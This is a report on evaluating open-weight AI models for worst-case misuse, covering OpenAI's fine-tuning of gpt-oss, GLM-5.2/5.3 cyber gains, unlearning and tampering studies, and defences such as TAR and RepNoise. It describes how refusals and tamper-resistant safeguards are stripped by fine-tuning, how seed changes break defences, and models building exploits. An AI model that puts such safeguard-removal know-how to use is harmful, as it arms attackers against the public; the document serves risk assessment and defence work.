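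Removing refusals and training with a browser, the two changes that had helped most in biology, were of little use in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss already never refused on the cybersecurity tests. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as spending too long on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

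The researchers also tried to raise the score by training the model to imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and by having it propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points.

They also estimated what a model could achieve through repeated attempts alone. The formula behind Meta's pass@10, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for *k* attempts, holds only if the attempts are independent. Real attempts resemble one another, and a model that misunderstands a puzzle once will probably misunderstand it again. The researchers therefore replaced *k* with *k*^α, where α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to 10 independent ones.

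The curve fitted to the measured scores reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. The researchers think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many in a private search for software flaws, but would be unlikely to on a live network. The estimate is rough because it extends the curve well beyond the data, but it gives developers a way to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given score.

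### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

OpenAI's framework also tracks AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI did not try to fine-tune gpt-oss to reach this level. It argued that the model was far below High and that a little more training was unlikely to change that, because the original training had already included many software and research tasks.

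OpenAI did test the released model and the version without refusals on such tasks. Its closed models o3 and o4-mini scored higher, although gpt-oss came within two points of o4-mini at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff. The cybersecurity results somewhat support the argument, since extra training had added little to general working skills there either.

Relying on an argument instead of a measurement was a reasonable way to save effort on a model so far from the threshold, but the argument gets weaker as models approach it. A developer planning to publish a stronger model should run the experiment.

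### The release decision

OpenAI considered three questions in making its decision. The first was whether the model as released reached High in any of the three tracked categories, and OpenAI's tests indicated that it did not. The second was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either, even with OpenAI's best training methods.

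Finally, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general. It concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

That last answer depended partly on timing, and the same measurements of gpt-oss might have supported a different one a few weeks earlier. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI cites these two as having caught up.

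On the other hand, OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and the other open models would probably have scored higher if they had been fine-tuned too. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. The researchers also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, since a series of small advances could bring open models to a dangerous level.

When OpenAI published the weights, it wrote that the results had "contributed to" its decision to do so. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, goes a little further and concludes that the release did limited new harm.

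### What METR could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on the method as outside reviewers. METR has published the fullest account of the review. It saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned o4-mini, and it met the researchers. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after the review, so the reviewers could still influence them.

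OpenAI accepted only recommendations that related to catastrophic risk, concerned the fine-tuning or the tests, and would take at most 14 working days to carry out. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval.

METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. It was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. o3 was already close to the High level, so a model's rating might well depend on that one score. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores, reran all the models, and added the dataset of flawed procedures.

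METR also asked OpenAI to state what resources it assumed an attacker would have, to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, and to show how scores changed with more computing at test time. METR believes OpenAI did all three. According to METR's table, OpenAI fully carried out eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the urgent ones.

By OpenAI's count, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11. It declined three that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to use best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best, in every test. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little benefit from doing more. That may have been right, but it is unwise to save effort on a worst-case test, especially when repeating it later cannot affect the release.

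METR's sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it relies on "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR pressed further, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them.

An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but not what score would have stopped the release. Thresholds fixed in advance protect much better if someone outside the company has seen them first. OpenAI also had METR remove from its account a comparison of the draft and the published paper on this issue, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

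### An upper bound for some attackers

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming* quotes Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, describing the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do. That is fair for the great majority of attackers, who lack OpenAI's software, data and staff. If OpenAI could not get the model past a certain level of capability in August 2025, a small group of criminals almost certainly could not have done so then.

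The result is a lower bound on what the most capable attackers could get out of the weights, since another team may find a way to get more. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity scores are probably "lower bounds on model capability".

The researchers list several things they did not try. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other work had found that models do better when software divides a task among several agents. They also did not restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

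Each further effort achieved little, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's testers came near the limit. But most of those efforts used one family of methods, reinforcement learning on top of a model that had already had a great deal of it. In cybersecurity, the model failed largely because it managed its time badly and gave up early. Better supporting software might correct such faults without making the model itself more capable.

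The study also did not cover a case that METR mentions as outside OpenAI's assumptions, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download those weights and build on them.

Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that models now exceed expert scores on most published multiple-choice tests in this field, up from mostly below them in early 2023. These tests can no longer separate a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one, because a model that answers textbook questions well may or may not be able to guide anyone through an experiment. Low scores are more informative than high ones, since a model that cannot find the mistake in a laboratory procedure lacks something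 a novice would need. OpenAI's case for release therefore depends heavily on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

The study's results also reflect the models available when it was done. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to ten months, a gap that has since narrowed. In biology, one of the four tests that SecureBio ran on gpt-oss covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that this later OpenAI model scored 68% on that test, higher than any human expert tested. Researchers could repeat the gpt-oss study on weights of that strength, but they should not expect the same result.

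### When a score falls just short

Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on some test as the sign of a dangerous model. The developer's best fine-tuned version scores 47%, the test is accurate to within three points, and better techniques will add five points over the next year.

If the developer hosts the model, 47% is an acceptable result. It can repeat the test every few months and tighten its filters or restrict access when the score passes 50%. If it publishes the weights, a later test may show that the score has reached 52%, but the developer cannot do anything about the copies already released. The open model would have needed to score no more than 42% at release to be as safe as the hosted one, leaving three points for error and five for later progress.

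The numbers are invented, and the allowance for later progress is the hardest to estimate, but the principle doesn't depend on them. A hosted model has to be below the threshold today, while an open one has to stay below it for as long as people might want to use it. A framework that applies the same pass mark to both is stricter about hosted models, when it should be stricter about open ones.

On this reasoning, gpt-oss had a wide margin on some tests and a thin one on others. Its ProtocolQA score was 26 points below the expert baseline, and it could not complete even the easier cyber ranges. On TroubleshootingBench the margin was only 11 points. On SecureBio's tests gpt-oss was level with o3, which was itself near the High level. Only weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. Without OpenAI's internal thresholds, outsiders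 cannot judge how close gpt-oss came to High overall.

The paper's researchers expect that even small open models may reach High capability if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace. Developers would then need safeguards beyond a favourable test result, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

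### Who else has used the method

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. OpenAI was the only developer in the survey by Casper and colleagues, from that time, to report such a test. In April 2026, Meta's framework made fine-tuning a standing requirement for open releases. But Meta had not yet published its full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open when it released the model, so people downloading the weights then could not see how hard Meta had tried to misuse them.

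OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for checking content against a safety policy. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* tested them in hostile conversations because anyone who downloads the weights can use them that way, even though OpenAI did not intend it. A specialised release therefore needs its own worst-case assessment, or at least a reason why the parent model's assessment still applies.

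Outsiders can do some of this testing when a developer does not. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 405 billion weights and found that removing the safeguards increased the danger more in larger models. Counting refusals therefore becomes a more misleading way to judge a model's danger as models get larger. But outsiders can run such a test only after the weights are public, unless the developer gives them early access.

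## What later training can add to released weights: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to guess how much more capable others could later make the model. Two Z.ai releases from summer 2026 provide some data for that guess. The company published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. It launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, with the weights to follow two weeks later (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). The new model's Hugging Face card, *GLM-5.3*, states that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

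A base model is the product of the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had the product of that first stage. The difference between the two models' scores shows what one team could add in about two months.

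### The scores before and after

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Carry out software engineering tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym | Find security flaws in software | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |

The gains were uneven: the CyberGym score rose by seven points, partly because GLM-5.2 could already do most of the tasks, while the ExploitBench score more than doubled. On ExploitGym, another test of exploitation, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

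Suppose a framework had required companies to withhold the weights of any model that scored 50 or higher on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 would have been more than 25 points below that threshold in June, which looks comfortable, but GLM-5.3 would have been above it in August. A ten-point margin on every test would have been enough for CyberGym but much too small for the other three.

Some of the difference may come from the testing. Z.ai's notes on the cyber tests describe the settings for GLM-5.3 but don't state whether GLM-5.2 ran under the same ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article, suggests that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, but accepts the scores as real. GLM-5.3 can also do serious work outside benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the model used Firefox security fixes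 that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What two governments found in July

Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2 between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared it with earlier closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI also tested it on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

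*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to Opus 4.6's. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

AISI wrote that its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to draw out their best performance. That may well be right for GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, but the August results show that AISI's estimate is little guide to how capable the weights could become with further training. GLM-5.3's extra skill probably came from the new training and not from refusing less, since AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

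How GLM-5.2 failed may have been a clue to what later training could add. On the simulated network it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell from such results whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. Z.ai's later training particularly improved performance on long tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss had also failed its cyber tests largely through poor working habits. A model that can carry out the techniques but stops too early may be closer to a threshold than its score suggests, so evaluators would do well to record why a model fails as well as how often.

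### Z.ai was not an ordinary attacker

The comparison shows that further training could make already public weights score much higher, but not that a criminal group could have done that training. Z.ai had trained the base model itself and had the staff, software and computers to continue. In its launch post, quoted by Interconnects, the company attributed the improvement to "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them".

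An environment here is a simulated workplace in which a model attempts tasks and software grades the results. Building good ones takes skill. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying that it had moved from coding exercises towards "real units of expert work", based on how engineers and researchers do their jobs. Interconnects argues that a laboratory cannot simply copy such environments, or the infrastructure to run them at scale, from a rival's model.

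The model's size is another obstacle. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, put the shared base at 743 billion parameters, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones. Private versions would not appear there, but few people who download a model this large seem to train it.

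A state programme or another AI company could overcome these obstacles more easily. Interconnects reports, with considerable uncertainty, that American data companies are selling to Chinese developers, and may be selling them the same training environments that American laboratories use. If such environments are for sale, a well-funded attacker may be able to buy part of what Z.ai had to build.

It is also unclear whether Z.ai continued training from the finished GLM-5.2 or went back to the base model and repeated the post-training on a larger scale. An outsider with only the finished weights would have to continue from those, which might work less well.

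Further post-training could make the base model more capable than GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's comparison, the best closed model solved 293 of the ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 130. Nobody knows how much of that gap more post-training could close.

### Abilities that ordinary tests miss

GLM-5.3 is an example of training that adds ability. Tests before release can also miss abilities that a model already has. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such tests can miss. The study applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Unlearning trains a model to lose its knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest, and in this study the subject was biology that could help someone do harm.

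The researchers used 11 techniques to attack 65 models produced in this way. Five of the techniques changed only the prompt, and the other six changed either the model's weights or its internal calculations as it ran.

The most successful unlearning method lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, about what random guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised it only to 28%, but tampering raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

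Sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid every unlearning method that had left the model useful. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. When AISI added prompt-based attacks that it had kept secret from the other researchers, the figure was 60 of 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a more cautious estimate of a model's worst behaviour, even for a company that plans to keep its weights private. It also needed less computation than the leading prompt-based attacks, so the computation required is a poor reason for a developer to leave it out.

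Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing with structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the load its designers expect. But all their models derive from one small model, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

The *Safety Gap Toolkit* helps explain why removing safeguards adds more danger in larger models. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying how often the model answers questions on a hazardous subject correctly by how often it complies with dangerous requests. In biology, accuracy in the Llama 3 family rose from about 55% in the model with one billion weights to about 85% in the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the released models to as much as 95%.

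With those round figures, the smallest model scores about 0.03 with its safeguards and 0.52 without them, while the largest scores 0.04 and 0.81.

The product is a rough measure. The accuracy questions are harmless stand-ins, and a model might do worse on dangerous ones. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to simple trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. A second method of removing the safeguards caused no such loss. The models tested had fairly basic safeguards.

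OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker would. This kind of test should uncover most of a model's hidden abilities, so a developer that runs it needs a margin only for abilities that people might add later.

Some of those additions require no training. Z.ai ran all three of its cyber tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model work on a computer. Such tools keep improving, and someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June can run the same weights in a better tool a year later. GLM-5.2 also did better with more time, solving 39 ExploitGym tasks instead of 29 when Z.ai raised the time limit from two hours to six. But GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, so a developer that had only given the older model more time would have seen a small part of the improvement that further training could bring.

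### Setting a margin

Under a pass mark that leaves room for test error and later progress, the developer may publish the weights only if *S* + *e* + *g* < *T*. Here *T* is the threshold, *S* is the best score the developer gets from worst-case fine-tuning, *e* is the error in the test, and *g* is the gain expected from later techniques.

The developer can measure *S* and estimate *e* by repeating the test. The value of *g* depends on who is trying to improve the model, how much they can spend and how long they have, so a framework has to state its assumptions about all three.

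*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. Each has several tiers, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

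Zhang wants developers to choose the attacker profile before they run the tests, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial. Otherwise a company that gets an awkward result can decide afterwards that it was only worried about weaker attackers. Naming the attacker also makes a conclusion more informative. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If Anthropic had said only that the risk was low, readers would not have known which attackers it was unsure about.

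A framework for open weights needs more than one profile, because less skilled people can download what a capable team has improved. It should therefore base *g* on the most capable team likely to improve the weights and share the result, even if its threshold concerns what a much less skilled person could do with them.

The assumed budget needs regular revision, since the same money buys more each year. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, notes that cheaper methods are making tampering more accessible. An attacker can also afford many attempts. AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network cost $46, and at that price $5,000 would pay for more than 100 runs.

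The estimate depends on how long an attacker works on a model, which may be weeks or years, and on how much the methods available to everyone improve during that time. An attacker with a small budget can wait for someone else to publish a better technique. The framework should therefore state how long it expects an attacker to work and how many months of progress it allows for.

Forecasting *g* is the hardest part. Developers could start with pairs like GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, where the base model stays the same and only the later training changes, and record the gain on each test. One pair is limited evidence for a forecast, and Z.ai's surprise at its own results suggests that the forecast range should be wide. The company is still better placed than anyone else to make the estimate. A developer about to publish one model is often already training its successor on the same base, and it could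 run the release tests on that unfinished successor too. If the successor is approaching the threshold, the older weights probably have less room below it than their own score suggests.

### A score of 60 against a threshold of 75

Suppose a company sets its threshold at 75 on a test of exploitation. The best version it can make by fine-tuning scores 60, and the test is accurate to within three points. Before testing, the company listed three attackers and the gain it expected from each. All the figures are invented.

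| Who improves the weights | Budget and period | Later gain | Projected score, including test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small criminal group | $50,000, one year | 2 to 6 points | 65 to 69 |
| Specialist team | $5 million, one year | 4 to 10 points | 67 to 73 |
| State programme | $50 million, two years | 8 to 20 points | 71 to 83 |

The company can publish the weights if it plans only for the criminal group and the specialist team, but not if it includes the state programme, because a gain of 12 points would reach the threshold. If every gain between 8 and 20 points is equally likely, the chance of gaining at least 12 is two in three. To pass with the state programme included, the model would have to score below 52.

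The company then has to decide whether to include the state programme in the calculation. The weights may add little to a state's ability to break into networks, since it has its own specialists. But if the concern is that the state's improved version will leak, or that the state will publish it, the company should count the full gain. The threshold alone doesn't settle this, so the company needs to specify in the framework what harm each profile represents.

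The GLM results suggest that these ranges are not extravagant. Points are an awkward way to carry gains from one test to another, because a model that scores 77 has less room to improve than one that scores 24. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, are more comparable. On CyberGym the odds rose from 3.4 to 5.5, or by a factor of 1.6. The factor was 2.4 on DeepSWE, 3.7 on ExploitBench and 8.2 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. (ExploitBench gives partial credit, so its factor is only approximate.)

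A score of 60 means odds of 1.5. If the odds for the company's model rose by the same factors, its score would reach 71, 78, 85 or 92. Three of these four scores are above the threshold, after about two months of work by a team like Z.ai's. A more typical attacker would presumably achieve less in the same time, but would have two years rather than two months.

### Would any model pass?

If a framework had to allow for every richer attacker or better technique that someone could imagine, no score would be low enough, and the margin would amount to a ban on open weights that nobody had openly decided on. Even in the bounded example, the highest passing score depends heavily on the assumptions. Planning for a state programme instead of a criminal group lowers it from just under 66 to just under 52, and the company could move it further by changing a few guesses.

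Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that evaluation should be proportional to the risks particular to open weights, since existing practice largely assumes closed deployment. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one fulfilled all four of the approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

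Their review suggests that the fear of excessive caution is premature, because most developers are not yet doing the testing that any margin would have to be based on. But proportional testing alone doesn't determine how large the margin should be. A company could test a model thoroughly, find that it scores 60, and still face the same argument about the next two years.

Proportionality can also require more demanding tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, requires an evaluation to be informative about the risk and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative. It adds that an informative evaluation must account for how people will access the model. For weights that anyone can retrain, this requirement rules out the least burdensome tests.

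Still, the computing needed for fine-tuning makes such tests particularly difficult to run across the thousands of open models, as Casper and colleagues point out. Most developers can afford short fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities, but not a campaign on the scale of Z.ai's. A framework could require short fine-tuning for every model that might be dangerous and reserve larger efforts for models that come near a threshold, as Meta's cyber rule does with its harder tests.

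A margin would still leave many models unaffected. With the largest of the four GLM factors, 8.2, and a threshold of 75, a model that scores 20 would rise only to 67, and any model that scores below about 27 would pass. The objection is stronger for models close to the frontier, where a large margin could block harmless releases. Such a margin is easier to justify for help with a biological weapon than for help with ordinary fraud, and the framework can set a different one for each.

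The developer can also narrow the range by waiting. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 behind an API until August, the public would have had the weights two months later. But Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 would have shown it roughly what two more months of training could add, and it could have used that result to judge the June weights.

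## Whether removable safeguards should count: refusal training and tamper resistance

Some models will exceed a framework's release threshold only when their safeguards are removed. A company that hosts such a model can keep the safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. A framework for open weights therefore has to specify whether removable safeguards count when the company compares a model with the threshold. OpenAI could leave this question open for gpt-oss because the model stayed below the company's High level even after OpenAI had trained away its refusals, but the developer of a more capable model will have to decide.

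### What Meta asks for

Version 2 of Meta's framework implies that a safeguard doesn't count if a realistic attacker could train it away. To release a model it has rated high risk, Meta needs mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower and withstand realistic attacks, which for open weights include further training.

Meta's example for biology is harder to reconcile with this. It uses BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to give information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier deployments. But it gives no separate figures for open weights and doesn't specify whether the portfolio includes retraining.

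If the portfolio contains only jailbreak prompts, a model could meet both figures even though a retrained copy would refuse almost nothing. If it includes retraining, few current models would pass, because a little fine-tuning usually removes trained refusals.

The 40% refusal rate is also a weak barrier against someone running the model in private. If attempts were independent, the model would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of complying at least once in five attempts.

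Meta also allows itself to consider how much misuse would cost attackers and whether they could get the computing power, materials or laboratory space they need. It could therefore give some credit to a safeguard that is expensive to remove, but it doesn't say how expensive removal would have to be.

### The case for counting them

Most people who download a model presumably run it unmodified or use a product that somebody else has built on it, and for them the refusals work as intended. Someone who asks for help with a crime on impulse may give up when the model refuses. Removing the safeguards takes some skill and effort, which will put off others.

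Durable safeguards also reduce accidents, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *TamperBench* measured this with a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35, while a version with a defence called CRL averaged 0.26. This modest improvement helps people who don't intend to misuse the model.

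*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes average-case safety, where ordinary users might remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, where adversaries want to remove it. The arguments for counting removable safeguards mostly concern average-case safety, while release thresholds for biological weapons and major cyberattacks mostly concern worst-case security.

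The cost of removing ordinary refusal training is also a weak deterrent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API, compromised a model's safety training. The paper's own conclusion is that restricting open weights misses the real problem, since closed models have the same weakness wherever the developer sells fine-tuning.

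That is a good reason to treat fine-tuning services with similar caution, as Meta's framework does. But a company can screen the data its customers submit and shut the service down. Its customers also don't receive the altered weights, so they can't pass them on.

### One stripped copy is enough

Suppose 1,000 of the people who download a model would use it to do serious harm if it didn't refuse, but only 20 of them know how to remove the safeguards. If those 20 keep their altered copies to themselves, the safeguards stop the other 980, and a framework that ignored the safeguards would overstate the danger by a factor of 50.

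Now suppose one person posts an altered copy online. If 90% of the remaining 980 people find and use it, the number misusing the model rises from 20 to 902, and the safeguards then stop fewer than one in ten people.

Making the safeguards harder to remove hardly changes this result so long as somebody still manages it and shares the copy:

| Share of would-be misusers able to remove the safeguards | People misusing the model if nobody shares a copy | People misusing it if one copy circulates |
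|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 902 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 900 |

The person who posts the copy need not mean any harm. Many people remove refusals because they find them annoying or want to study the model. If 1,000 of the million downloaders did so, and each had an independent 1% chance of posting the result, the chance that at least one would post it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%.

All these figures are invented. The 90% is the most doubtful, because hosting sites may take copies down and some people won't trust a file from a stranger. But even if only half of the 980 used the copy, 510 people would be misusing the model instead of 20.

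People do share such copies. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The number of uncensored versions doesn't show how many people use them or how well they work, but one that works well would be enough to give anyone who downloads it a model without safeguards.

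A removable safeguard works until somebody posts the first usable copy of the model without it. If that takes two weeks and people use the model for two years, the safeguard has worked for about 2% of that time. A safeguard that took a year to defeat would be much more useful, so people writing a framework need to know how long safeguards can last.

### Safeguards trained to resist removal

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. They applied their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the small Meta model that Che and colleagues later used in their tampering tests.

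The researchers first disrupted the model's internal representations of hazardous material, so that it could no longer answer questions on the subject. They then ran 750 rounds of training against simulated attackers. In each round, software fine-tuned the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, measured what the attacked version could do, and adjusted the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. (A step is one update of the weights.) At the same time, they penalised changes that damaged the model's ordinary abilities. The training therefore minimised a weighted sum:

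*a* × (success of the attacked model) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

For biology and cybersecurity, *a* was four times *b*.

They assumed that the attacker had limited computing power and would not spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since someone who could spend that much could train a model without safeguards. They ran up to 26 test attacks with different data and settings, each lasting 500 steps by default, and measured the results on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%.

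| Subject | Original model | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | Best alternative method, average after attacks | General knowledge, original → with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR did far better than every other method on these figures, although it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. It did much less to preserve refusals, which Meta's biology criterion measures. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

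The researchers acknowledged that TAR held up less well against some forms of fine-tuning that need less compute and in some unfamiliar settings. They expected later work to fix this and presented their results as evidence that progress was possible.

### How much depends on the test

Qi and colleagues then tested the published TAR models, along with models protected by RepNoise, an earlier method designed to turn a model's representations of harmful material into random noise. They assumed the same kind of attacker as each method's developers had, and mostly varied details of the test.

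One of those details was the random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order in which a model sees its training data. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each with different seeds. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the model's biology score back to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR. The reported results were accurate, but an attacker who failed could try again with a different seed.

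Slightly changing the training settings or using standard training software instead of the researchers' own made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. Once they stabilised those steps, the model regained most of what it was supposed to have lost. Fine-tuning on unrelated material also brought back much of the knowledge, so the method had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

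The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when testers put the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this fault and would have passed under a framework that covered only hazardous questions. However, it often gave nonsensical replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

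Averages can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. An earlier version of the TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, only two of which were of the type that broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 65%, the average is under 28%, which looks like a strong defence.

*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had already reported the problem with seeds. At a given setting, the safeguard survived three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed on the first pass with another.

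*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same instability when it compared RepNoise with BECON, a newer defence meant to slow harmful fine-tuning. In three runs of one attack, the RepNoise model's harmfulness scores were 16, 44 and 37, while the BECON model's stayed between 24 and 28. A developer who saw only the first run would have chosen RepNoise, which did worse on average.

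### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test these defences, the best last several hundred steps. They also point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

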